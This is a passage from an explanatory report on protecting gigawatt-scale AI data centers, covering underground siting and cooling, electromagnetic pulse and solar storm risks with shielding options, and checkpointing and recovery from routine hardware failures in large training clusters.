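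The IAEA still had not been able to inspect Iran's damaged nuclear sites a year after the strikes (Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026)). In October 2026, Grossi said he saw no evidence that Iran had repaired them (Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026)).

Accelerators tolerate vibration and sudden power loss much better than centrifuges do, so a similar attack on an underground AI hall might leave most of them working, but they would be useless until workers restored power and cooling. A training run would make no progress while the tunnels were blocked, whereas uranium can sit behind the same rubble for months and keep its value.

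Iran also benefits from secrecy. As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know the exact location of one underground site in Isfahan, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). A gigawatt AI campus would be much harder to hide because its power lines and waste heat must reach the surface.

### Removing a gigawatt of heat

To remove a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C, a site needs:

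1,000,000 kW ÷ (4.18 kJ/kg·°C × 10°C) ≈ 23,900 kg per second

The cooling water flows at about 24 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. At two meters per second, it needs an inlet pipe and an outlet pipe, each about four meters across. The pumps use about three megawatts for every ten meters they lift the water. Letting the water warm by 20°C instead of 10°C halves the flow.

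The rock around an underground data center can't absorb a gigawatt of heat for long. If the cavern walls were typical granite and stayed 20°C warmer than the rock behind them, each square meter of wall would absorb only about five watts after a year, so a gigawatt would need about 190 square kilometers of wall. Stored water can absorb the heat for short periods. If the water warmed by 10°C, an hour's heat would take 86,000 cubic meters and a day's heat more than two million.

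The heat therefore has to leave through equipment or water outside the shelter. Dry coolers for a gigawatt would need about 28,000 square meters of air intakes, ten times the area calculated earlier for 100 megawatts. The coolers would be as exposed as those on a surface campus. Spreading them around the mountain helps if their pipes are also separate.

A fjord, a lake or the sea makes a better outlet for heat because the site then needs only intakes and outfalls, which are smaller than coolers and can lie underwater. They can still clog or break, so a well-protected site needs several, far apart. Lefdal Mine, a data center in a former Norwegian mine, takes water from a fjord at a constant 8°C, according to *Lefdal Mine* by Rittal, one of its suppliers. ABB, another supplier, says that because the halls lie below sea level, Lefdal doesn't need large pumps to lift the water to its heat exchangers.

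### Power, air, flooding and fire

Power lines run to a surface substation, and cables carry the electricity into the mountain through tunnels. Operators can put the transformers underground too, but many contain flammable oil, and a replacement has to fit through the tunnel. Two cable tunnels with separate entrances protect against a collapse in one, though not against the loss of a substation that feeds both.

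Burying a whole power plant makes the heat problem worse. A gas plant that is 45% efficient burns 2.2 gigawatts of fuel to make one gigawatt of electricity. The other 1.2 gigawatts become heat, more than the computers produce. The plant also needs air and exhaust shafts. It is probably better to leave the main plant outside and bury only enough generation to run the pumps, save a checkpoint and copy it elsewhere.

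Staff need fresh air, and damaged batteries can release flammable gas, so even a liquid-cooled hall needs ventilation. Each air shaft is a gap in the rock, as the attack on Fordow showed. The blast valves and angled passages used in surface buildings can help protect the shafts, and spacing the shafts widely makes it less likely that one attack will block them all.

A hall below sea level saves pumping energy but can flood. A broken pipe carrying 24 cubic meters of water a second could flood 120,000 square meters, as much floor space as Lefdal offers, to a depth of one meter in about 83 minutes. In a mine with several levels, the lowest would fill sooner. Valves close to the intake and watertight doors between halls can limit the damage.

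Smoke from a fire fills a tunnel quickly, and firefighters have few ways in. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the storage company Iron Mountain runs a data center, has only one entrance road. A single road is easy to guard but also easy to block. Strong internal doors help contain a fire. *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй* (ServerNews, 2026) describes a data center in a former Soviet bunker near Moscow that has isolated compartments with heavy airtight doors.

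Everyday maintenance is also slower, because technicians at a large cluster constantly replace failed parts and every part has to come through the tunnels. ServerNews gives an underground data center a working life of 15 to 20 years, long enough for several generations of chips. If a new generation needs more power or coolant than the tunnels can carry, the owner has to widen them or leave part of the hall empty.

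### Existing underground data centers

Most underground data centers use old mines, caves or military shelters, and the table describes four of them. The depths come from Miller and CleanTechnica's *Norwegian Data Center Finds The Ideal Home In A Retired Mine* (2018). Lefdal's power comes from Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*, and Iron Mountain's floor area comes from Jones's *Corporations dig deeper* (2025). The power range for Tencent, a Chinese internet company, assumes 300 to 500 watts for each of its 300,000 planned servers.

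| Site | Location in the ground | Power or size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | About 30 m below the city, in a 1943 shelter | About 1.5 MW of backup generators | Hosting for an internet provider's customers |
| Lefdal Mine, Norway | 150 m into a mountainside | Room for 200 MW, with 10 MW in use at the time of the report | High-performance computing for various customers |
| Tencent, Guizhou, China | Tunnels through a hill | Perhaps 90–150 MW when full | Storing and processing the company's data |
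| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | Former limestone mine | 330,000 square feet of data center space | Finance, government and healthcare data |

Lefdal's 150 meters is the distance into the mountain, not the thickness of rock above the halls. At its full 200 megawatts, Lefdal would supply only a fifth of the power for a one-gigawatt campus. The 10 megawatts in use would have powered fewer than 100 Nvidia Blackwell racks.

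Surface campuses are also getting larger. OpenAI plans a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, 16 times Lefdal's full capacity, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). It has also leased an Ohio campus with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

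Bringing in electricity and taking out heat are harder problems for a large underground data center than finding floor space. A gigawatt would supply about 10,000 racks at 100 kilowatts each. At three square meters per rack, including aisles, the racks would take up 30,000 square meters, a quarter of the 120,000 that Business Norway gives for Lefdal. Pumps and power equipment need much more room.

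### Proposals from 2026

In October 2026, The Renaissance System, a company founded that year, proposed an underground data center with 1,000 megawatts of computers on 30 acres. The facility would use no grid electricity or municipal water, and the company promises protection against drones and electromagnetic pulses. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, describes the performance figures as design targets that nobody has verified in the field. The company hopes to sign its first agreements in early 2027.

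Removing the heat from such a small area would be difficult. A gigawatt over 30 acres is about eight kilowatts per square meter, roughly eight times the strength of direct midday sunlight. With ordinary dry coolers, the air openings would total nearly half the site's area.

Russia's digital ministry responded to Ukrainian drone strikes on Yandex and Sberbank data centers by recommending that new strategic data centers be built underground or in bunkers. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) explains that a data center is strategic if its loss would disrupt government functions for an hour or more. The guidance also requires that protective structures keep the cooling and power running, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). This requirement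 is sensible after Natanz, but it is difficult to meet at a gigawatt-scale site.

The telecom company Rostelecom is discussing an underground data center with the mining company Nornickel. Sources told a Russian newspaper that burial could protect against drones and some missiles (Meduza, *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers*, 2026). Rostelecom treats burial as the last of three levels of protection, after a backup site for data and several dispersed computing sites.

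### Costs and build times

Larry Hall, whose company Survival Condo sells bunkers, told Semafor in March 2026 that a new nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the US, twice as much as one on the surface. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for a surface site. Semafor estimates that a shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers.

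Hall has an interest in selling bunkers, and his designs have little track record. They call for bunkers 200 feet underground with nine-foot concrete walls, but the builders Jones interviewed in early 2025 cited no completed data center projects. One physicist told Jones that such a bunker would probably survive a warhead landing more than about 1,000 feet away but be damaged by a direct hit.

Other estimates are lower. According to ServerNews, Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting told a Russian newspaper that underground data centers cost 30 to 40% more than comparable surface sites because of mining, waterproofing and ventilation. Using an existing cavern can even save money. UBS, which lent to Lefdal, estimates that construction there costs 30 to 50% less per megawatt than is usual in the industry. These figures describe different projects. A company that needs a gigawatt may also not find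 a suitable mine near enough water and power.

Cost per square foot is also a poor guide for an AI campus, because chips make up most of the budget. A developer's plan described by H2Tech (2025) fits five gigawatts into 15 million square feet, or three million square feet per gigawatt. At Hall's prices, the shell for a gigawatt would cost $6 billion underground and $3 billion on the surface. The extra $3 billion is only about 8% of the $38 billion that a gigawatt campus costs at Atlanta's prices.

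Patrikeev's percentages give a similar result. Applied to PitchBook's average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt, they add between $3.2 billion and $4.3 billion to the cost of a gigawatt site, or 8 to 11% of the total. Both estimates could be too low, because neither comes from a project with pipes and cable tunnels large enough for a gigawatt.

Energy savings recover little of this cost. Engineers measure a data center's efficiency by dividing its total power by the power its computers use. ABB gives Lefdal a ratio of 1.08 to 1.15, and Rittal compares the site with a German average of 1.7. Large modern surface sites are already much better than that average. If cold water cut a gigawatt campus's ratio from 1.2 to 1.1, it would save 100 megawatts, worth about $44 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. Repaying $3 billion would then take nearly 70 years. A surface campus on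 the same fjord could save almost as much, because most of the benefit comes from the water rather than the rock.

For a frontier lab, the delay may matter more than the construction cost. At Atlanta's prices, a gigawatt of equipment provides about $7.6 billion of computing a year. A lab waiting for a cavern can put off buying the chips, so it doesn't lose that whole sum, but it has to compete without their computing power.

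Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Semafor that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Copies don't replace lost computing power, but they produce little heat and take up little space, so they are much easier to bury than a cluster. Spare transformers are also easier to bury, since they can sit in a tunnel without cooling.

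## Electromagnetic pulse and geomagnetic storms

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electrical equipment across a continent without any blast reaching the ground. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of electric and magnetic fields that drives current through cables and power lines. The sun sometimes causes a slower disturbance, called a geomagnetic storm, which can damage the power grid but doesn't damage computers directly.

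### Three pulses from one explosion

Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons loose in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them radiate a very short pulse, E1, toward the ground. Later radiation from the explosion produces E2, which resembles the pulse from a nearby lightning strike.

E3 begins when the fireball's electrically charged gas pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside for about ten seconds. Debris then heats a patch of the upper atmosphere, which rises across the magnetic field for up to five minutes and induces electric fields in the ground below.

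The field strengths in the table come from Horton's *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019), and most of the durations come from Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund.

| Part | Duration | Typical peak field | Equipment most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than a millionth of a second | Up to 50,000 volts per meter | Electronics, especially on long copper cables |
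| E2 | A millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per meter | Equipment without lightning protection |
| E3 | One second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometer | Long power lines and their transformers |

Cables pick up E1 the way an antenna picks up a radio signal. *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US government's National Coordinating Center for Communications, gives a worst case of about 300,000 volts on an overhead power line and 20,000 volts on cables inside an unshielded building. Burying the incoming cable cuts the induced voltage by more than a factor of ten. A phone with nothing plugged into it is fairly safe, though the network it needs may fail.

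E1 from a single explosion can reach about three million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, according to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. Most of that area would experience less than the peak field.

### Why a solar storm resembles only E3

A geomagnetic storm begins when charged particles from the sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field. The changes take seconds to hours, which is far too slow to produce anything like E1 or E2, but they induce electric fields in the ground, as E3 does. E3's field may be about three times as strong as a storm's, but a storm lasts much longer.

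The ground field acts along the whole length of a power line. It pushes current through the line, down through a grounded transformer at one end and back through the earth to the other. Suppose the field is 35 volts per kilometer, and a 100-kilometer line has a total resistance of five ohms, including its transformers and ground connections:

35 V/km × 100 km = 3,500 V

3,500 V ÷ 5 Ω = 700 A

The same field produces only 70 volts across a campus two kilometers wide, so the main danger comes through the grid connection. Submarine cables are also exposed because they contain a long copper conductor that powers their amplifiers.

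The current in the line is nearly direct because the ground field changes slowly. Normally, alternating current magnetizes a transformer's iron core one way and then the other. A direct current adds steady magnetization in one direction, so for part of each cycle the core saturates, meaning it can't magnetize any further. Birchfield, in research for EPRI, describes the results as extra heating, distorted currents and a greater need for reactive power, which the grid uses to maintain its voltage. If many transformers saturate together, the voltage can collapse and black out a region even if no transformer burns out.

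### What past storms did

On March 13, 1989, a geomagnetic storm caused seven separate failures on Quebec's grid within 57 seconds. The whole grid went from normal operation to collapse in 92 seconds, and about six million people lost power for nine hours. The magnetic field over the region was changing by about 480 nanotesla per minute.

Other storms have been more intense. Instruments have recorded magnetic field changes above 2,000 nanotesla per minute at similar latitudes on at least three occasions, and accounts of older storms suggest nearly 5,000. The engineering company Metatech simulated a storm of 4,800 nanotesla per minute over the eastern United States and concluded that the country could lose more than 70% of its electrical service, with some areas waiting months for repairs.

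The May 2024 storm was the first since 2003 to reach the top of the five-level US scale. It disrupted satellite navigation, and New Zealand's grid operator switched off some lines as a precaution, but no large blackout followed. This outcome suggests that well-run grids can cope with a strong storm. It is weaker evidence that they could cope with a repeat of the 1859 Carrington event, the strongest on record, which drove enough current through telegraph lines to cause sparks.

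### What 80 decibels means

Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB). Every 20 dB cuts the field strength to a tenth:

Reduction factor = 10^(dB ÷ 20)

An 80 dB shield cuts the field by a factor of 10,000, from 50,000 volts per meter to five. A 30 dB shield cuts it by a factor of about 32, to roughly 1,600 volts per meter.

The 80 dB figure is associated with MIL-STD-188-125-1, a US military standard for command and communications sites that must keep working through a nuclear attack. The details below come from an older edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998). The current edition, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021), sets minimum performance but does not prescribe a design.

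1. **Metal enclosure.** Builders surround the equipment with steel or copper on all six sides and close every seam, usually by welding. People enter through two doors in sequence, with interlocks that keep one of them shut.
2. **Filtered power entries.** Each incoming power wire passes through a surge arrester and a filter. Together they must reduce a 2,500-amp test pulse to no more than 10 amps. The last 16 meters of a grid cable run underground.
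3. **Waveguide openings.** Air and coolant enter through metal tubes too narrow for the pulse's radio waves to travel along. The 1998 limits imply air-filled tubes about 10 centimeters wide and 40 centimeters long. Water lets longer waves into a tube of the same width, so coolant channels may have to be narrower.
4. **Fiber in place of copper.** Equipment outside the shield converts data signals to light. A fiber cable with no metal in it then enters through another waveguide.
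5. **Surge arresters.** Any remaining copper line needs an arrester, as do pumps, fans and sensors outside the shield. E1 rises about 100 times faster than a lightning surge, so an ordinary lightning arrester may let through three times its rated voltage.
6. **Testing and upkeep.** Engineers inject current pulses into the cables and measure how much of a radio signal gets through the walls. They retest the affected area whenever someone cuts a new opening. Damage to a shield has no effect on everyday operation, so staff may not notice it otherwise.

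The last step could be difficult at an AI site, where each new generation of chips brings new pipes and cables.

### Four levels of protection

The National Coordinating Center for Communications grades protection by how long an outage the owner can accept.

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main protection | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days or longer | Lightning arresters, with spare equipment unplugged and wrapped in foil or stored in metal containers | One week of fuel |
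| 2 | Hours | EMP-rated arresters, a high-quality UPS, and metal-free fiber or shielded cables | Protected from pulses arriving through the grid |
| 3 | Minutes | At least 30 dB of shielding around critical equipment | 30 days of protected power and fuel |
| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 dB of shielding, built and tested to military standards | At least 30 days, plus another source of generation |

A training run can wait for days, so these definitions seem to put an AI campus at Level 1 or 2. Federal advice quoted in Defense One (2022) also lets owners who can tolerate outages rely on restarting equipment or repairing it with spares. But no company keeps a spare set of accelerators for a whole campus. The levels account better for downtime than for the loss of equipment, which can cost tens of billions of dollars at an AI campus.

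Some halls may already have useful shielding. By the guide's rules of thumb, a windowless concrete building provides about 10 dB, metal siding 20 dB and an all-metal building 30 dB. At 30 dB, the worst-case 20,000 volts on indoor cables falls to about 630 volts. Commercial equipment normally has to work through 500-volt pulses on its data lines, and by the guide's estimate, damage begins at 1,000 volts or more. An all-metal hall might therefore protect its computers from permanent damage if the openings for pipes and cables don't let the pulse in.

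### What equipment tests have found

*Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) explains that laboratories can test equipment by exposing it to an electromagnetic field or by injecting a pulse into its cables. In *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (2020), Rooney, Bollen and colleagues used both methods on three models of protective relay, the device that signals a circuit breaker to open. Two models showed no response in fields of 74,000 to 90,000 volts per meter, well above the usual 50,000. The display froze on one of the two samples of the third model.

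Pulses through the cables did more harm than the field itself. The researchers then added arresters to an ordinary open rack with no metal enclosure. Two of the three models survived the largest military test pulse undamaged, and the third failed only at more than five times the level that had damaged it before. The sample was small, but EPRI's results were similar. In its tests, relays withstood the field better than expected but failed at lower cable voltages.

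There appear to be no public EMP tests of modern AI servers or accelerators. Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* warns that a pulse can permanently damage data center equipment. According to a summary of a technical report from the IEC, an international electrical standards body, many simulator tests caused no failures, but modern electronics are more sensitive.

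The closest evidence for servers comes from the US government guide, which models equipment on 100-foot copper Ethernet cables. It assumes that currents of 5 amps disrupt the equipment and 10 amps damage it. With 30 dB of protection, none of the modeled equipment is damaged. An AI hall uses fiber for many of its longer data links, so its accelerators may be less exposed than the pumps, sensors and power controls that use long copper cables. Only a test on a complete rack, with its power and cooling connected, could confirm this.

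### How much of the grid would fail

EPRI's 2019 study is the most detailed public analysis of how a high-altitude nuclear explosion would affect the US transmission grid. Over three years, EPRI modeled the voltages that a single explosion would induce and compared them with the voltages at which equipment failed in laboratory tests. It estimated that a peak E1 field of 25,000 volts per meter would damage or disrupt about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines in one of the country's large grids, and that a field of 50,000 volts per meter would affect about 15%.

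For E3, the researchers used a peak of 35 volts per kilometer and 11 possible target locations. They found that the voltage could collapse across several states, but that widespread damage to large transformers was unlikely. EPRI (2017) had also found that only a limited number of transformers risked heat damage. EPRI concluded that a nationwide blackout lasting years was unrealistic, and that recovery would resemble recovery from other large blackouts if utilities first protected their electronics against E1.

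The EMP Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2001, was far more pessimistic. *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2018), its executive report, describes EMP as an existential threat to the country. The Commission's chairman, William Graham, warned that a year-long national blackout could kill most Americans. The Commission's relay tests found malfunctions and some damage at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while the relays EPRI tested failed at 15,000 to 80,000 volts. The Commission also used Soviet test data to calculate a peak E3 field of 85 volts per kilometer for the southern United States.

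The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) sides with the Commission. The task force, whose members come from the military, government, universities and industry, objects that EPRI considered only one explosion, at a height that lowers the peak E1 field by about 65%. It also argues that E1 could disable the relays that should protect transformers from E3 moments later. EPRI expected the eastern grid to lose about 28,000 megawatts of demand, about 40% of the loss in the 2003 blackout. The task force finds this estimate implausible because that blackout began with a few trees touching power lines, whereas EMP would cause faults at thousands of points at once.

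EPRI's main conclusion is also broader than its evidence. It studied transmission but not power plants or local distribution, and it couldn't determine how a grid would behave with thousands of damaged relays. EPRI later found preliminary signs that E1 could cause widespread damage in distribution systems too.

The Commission's case has gaps too, since relay failures at low voltages don't show that the whole country would lose power for a year. After a US nuclear test in 1962, 36 strings of streetlights failed in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid* takes the lack of wider damage as evidence that E1 would be unlikely to cripple the grid, but Hawaii had few sensitive electronics at the time.

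Neither side is fully independent. Utilities pay for EPRI's work. One main author of the US government guide advised the Commission, and another runs Metatech, which carried out the Commission's relay tests and simulated the extreme solar storm.

Simulations have not settled how a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would affect the grid. In *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids*, May, Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran 700 simulated events on an artificial grid because the effects on real equipment are so uncertain. Site owners can reasonably plan for a regional blackout, which even EPRI considers possible. A months-long outage is harder to rule out than EPRI's summary suggests.

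### Choices for a gigawatt campus

The first option is to shield everything. The National Coordinating Center for Communications says Level 3 costs far less than 1% of the system's price at many sites, and Level 4 costs 1 to 5% if designers include it from the start. A gigawatt campus at Atlanta's prices costs about $38 billion, so Level 3 would add less than $380 million and Level 4 would add $380 million to $1.9 billion.

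These percentages may not hold at such a scale. The 1998 military standard sets targets of fewer than 20 pipe openings, fewer than 10 air openings and no more than two grid feeders per shield. Cooling a gigawatt with water flowing at two meters per second would take about 1,500 tubes, each 10 centimeters wide, to carry the water into the shield and another 1,500 to carry it out. Builders can bundle tubes to reduce the number of openings, or give each hall its own shield, but every joint could leak.

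Power would cost even more. At Level 4, the site has to run without the grid for at least 30 days. A one-gigawatt site would need 195 million liters of diesel for that, or about 5,100 tanker loads. A gas plant would add about 13% to the cost of the campus, not counting protection for its controls or fuel supply. An owner who only wants the accelerators to survive can skip the independent power supply and wait for the grid to return. For that owner, 30 dB of shielding and good arresters may be worth the price in new halls.

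The second option is to shield only the controls and stored checkpoints. WaterISAC's *EMP Shielding Best Practices for Critical Infrastructure* describes federal advice to group critical equipment in protected racks, rooms or buildings. Protecting $100 million of this equipment at 5% of its cost would take $5 million. A room that draws one megawatt would need only about five tankers of diesel to run for 30 days. Keeping an unplugged copy of a checkpoint in a closed metal container would cost even less. This option saves the training state and helps staff restart the cooling, but leaves the accelerators exposed.

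The third option is to rely on distant copies, which requires no shielding at the campus. The copies must be very far away, because a circle of three million square miles has a radius of almost 1,000 miles. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses, about 700 miles apart, could both lie inside it. At least one copy should therefore be on another continent or in a shielded store. Even then, the company may have no working cluster to load it on.

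Shielded controls and a protected copy of the training state are the best value at an existing campus. The percentages above exclude retrofits, and there is no comparable figure for sealing a finished hall around working pipes and cables. WBDG describes modular wall panels and doors for retrofits. These suit a control room much better than a hall full of racks. Horton told EPRI Journal that military measures, which were not designed for substations, are very costly there. His objection probably also applies to existing AI halls.

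### Protecting the transformers

This shielding doesn't protect against a solar storm, which reaches the site through the power lines. One remedy is a blocking device, a capacitor between a transformer's windings and the ground that lets alternating current through but stops direct current. Blocking direct current at one transformer can push more of it through others nearby, so the utility has to study the surrounding grid first.

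Another remedy is to use a transformer whose grid-side windings are not grounded, so the current has no path. WBDG recommends this for lines feeding a protected building. It is harder to adopt at transmission voltages, where utilities usually ground the windings to limit stress on their insulation.

Blocking devices would probably cost little compared with the rest of the campus. At an assumed $1 million each, protecting ten main transformers would cost $10 million, as much as a gigawatt site loses when its equipment sits idle for half a day. Even at several times that price, the devices could be worthwhile for transformers that take years to replace.

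Operating procedures cost less and work best against solar storms. Forecasters can often see a storm coming 18 to 72 hours ahead, and satellites give a firmer warning 20 to 45 minutes before it arrives. Utilities can postpone maintenance, reduce the load on vulnerable transformers and prepare to cut demand before the voltage collapses. An AI company can save a checkpoint, copy it elsewhere and lower its power use.

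A campus with its own generation can also disconnect from the grid until the storm passes, which separates its transformers from the long lines that collect the current. It should arrange this with the grid operator beforehand. A nuclear explosion may come with a few minutes' warning or none, so protection against E3 must already be in place.

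## Checkpoints and recovery from routine hardware failure

Nuclear explosions and severe solar storms are rare, but a large cluster loses a chip, a cable or a server several times a day. Operators can't prevent all of these failures, so they limit the lost computing time by saving checkpoints often and getting the cluster running again quickly.

### What a checkpoint contains

Most of a checkpoint is numbers stored for each of the model's parameters. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count 14 bytes per parameter for a common training method. Two bytes hold the weight that the chips calculate with, four hold a more precise copy of it, and eight hold two running averages that the optimizer uses to choose the next adjustment. A model with two trillion parameters therefore has a checkpoint of about 28 terabytes. The position in the training data and the random-number seeds add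 very little.

Each accelerator saves its own part of the model. If 8,192 of them split a 28-terabyte checkpoint, each writes about 3.4 gigabytes. The parts can be combined only if they all come from the same training step, so after a crash the software has to find the latest step for which every part survives.

Checkpoints can be stored in several places. Those closest to the accelerator are the fastest to write and reload, but a failure is more likely to destroy them along with the working copy.

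| Location of the copy | Usually survives | Lost if |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | A crash of the training software | The chip fails or loses power |
| The same server's main memory | A crash of the training software | The server fails or loses power |
| A neighboring server's memory | The loss of one server | Both servers fail or lose power |
| The server's own disk | A power cut | The disk or server breaks |
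| Remote storage | The loss of a rack or the whole cluster | The storage system fails too |

The server copies the training state from its accelerators to main memory, then sends it onward while training continues. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports tests in which a standard method stopped the GPUs for 7 to 13 seconds at each save. ByteDance's method used idle moments on the network and stopped them for at most 0.04 seconds. It could save after every step and slow training by less than 1%.

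The choice of neighbor depends on which failures the operator expects. ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group of servers when it can't tell which one is faulty, so it keeps each server's backup outside that group. Han and colleagues put the backup in the same rack to avoid slower transfers between racks. If the rack loses power, their system recovers from remote storage. It also keeps older copies in memory until every server has finished uploading the new checkpoint, because a failure during the upload could otherwise set the run back further.

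### From a failure to the next step

In ordinary training, recovery from a failure takes six steps.

1. The software detects the failure. ByteDance checks its servers every 2 to 30 seconds, depending on the component, and so finds many faults long before the usual ten-minute timeout.
2. It isolates the faulty server. This can be difficult because one stuck GPU leaves thousands of others waiting. Meta built a tool that traces which GPU the others are waiting for, and it named the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 staged failures. ByteDance puts speed before precision. When a run hangs, it may remove eight servers at once even though only one or two are faulty.
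3. A spare replaces the faulty server. Asking Meta's private cloud for machines can take up to five minutes, so both companies keep spares ready. ByteDance's method calls for four spares in a cluster of 1,024 servers.
4. The GPUs reconnect. At Meta this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with the company's own communication software. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, report that Meta's software starts a 96,000-GPU run up to 11 times faster than Nvidia's standard version.
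5. The servers reload the checkpoint. Remote storage can slow down if they all read from it at once. In the system that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, a single replica fetches the checkpoint and passes it to the others over the cluster's fast network.
6. The cluster recomputes the steps it lost. The first step after a restart can take several minutes at Meta, compared with about 20 seconds normally, because the software has to compile code and load data again.

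At 98,000 GPUs, the whole process took Meta up to ten minutes.

### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose each save stops training for a time C, the cluster saves once every interval T, and the mean time between failures is M. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys T/2 of work, and the share lost this way is T/(2M):

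Share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M)

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

Best interval = √(2 × C × M)

With a five-second save and a failure every 18 minutes (1,080 seconds):

√(2 × 5 × 1,080) ≈ 104 seconds

At that interval, the cluster spends 4.8% of its time saving and another 4.8% repeating lost work.

Smaller clusters can save much less often. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule and reports that the trillion-parameter Ling-1T model used an interval of 48 minutes, which would be ideal for a run that failed once a day and took 48 seconds to save. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) studied a 504-GPU cluster that failed about every 56 hours. Its operators waited roughly three times as long between saves as the rule recommends, and 23 failed runs lost an average of 0.98 hours of work each. By the formula, waiting that long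 raises the total loss by two thirds, but failures were so rare that the extra loss was only about one percentage point of running time.

The rule leaves out restart time. If failures come every 18 minutes and each restart takes ten, restarting uses 56% of the cluster's time, nearly six times as much as saving checkpoints and repeating lost work combined. Halving the restart time to five minutes would free 28% of the cluster's time, compared with about 3% from halving the save time from 5 seconds to 2.5.

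*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that includes restart time. For the same example, it gives 135 seconds between saves, so a long restart only modestly changes how often to save. Lee, Chen and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as clusters grow. At 600,000 GPUs, they project a failure about every five minutes and a full restart of more than an hour, so the cluster would almost never finish restarting before the next failure.

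### How often Meta's clusters fail

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, the job was interrupted about once every two and a half hours. It still spent 95 to 97% of its time training. The table lists the causes of the run's 678 unexpected interruptions.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
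|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal data links | 122 | 18.0% |
| GPU communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU calculation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
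| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown, including two cooling faults | 20 | 2.9% |

Meta attributes 78% of the interruptions to hardware. Incorrect GPU calculations used to be the leading cause, but the company fixed specific faults and began removing faulty GPUs faster. The overall rate seems to have fallen too. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day.

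The rate at 32,000 GPUs was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a cluster of 98,000 GPUs, which has about 12,300 servers, would have 28 interruptions a day, or one every 51 minutes. Meta's researchers assume a failure every 18 minutes for about 100,000 GPUs. The paper calls the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

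An older Meta study, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), found 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers a day on one research cluster and 2.34 on another. At the higher rate, 12,300 servers would have a failure every 18 minutes. This is probably where the number comes from, though neither paper makes the connection.

The result depends heavily on which failure rate is used. With a failure every 51 minutes, ten-minute restarts would leave 80% of the time for training instead of 44%.

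### Restarting only the failed replica

Meta tested its replica-based recovery on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. It divided the GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192, and each replica held a full copy of a model with several trillion parameters.

At the end of each step, the replicas exchange gradients, the adjustments each has calculated from its share of the data. If one replica fails, the others wait 60 seconds, drop it from the exchange and continue. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement server and restarts.

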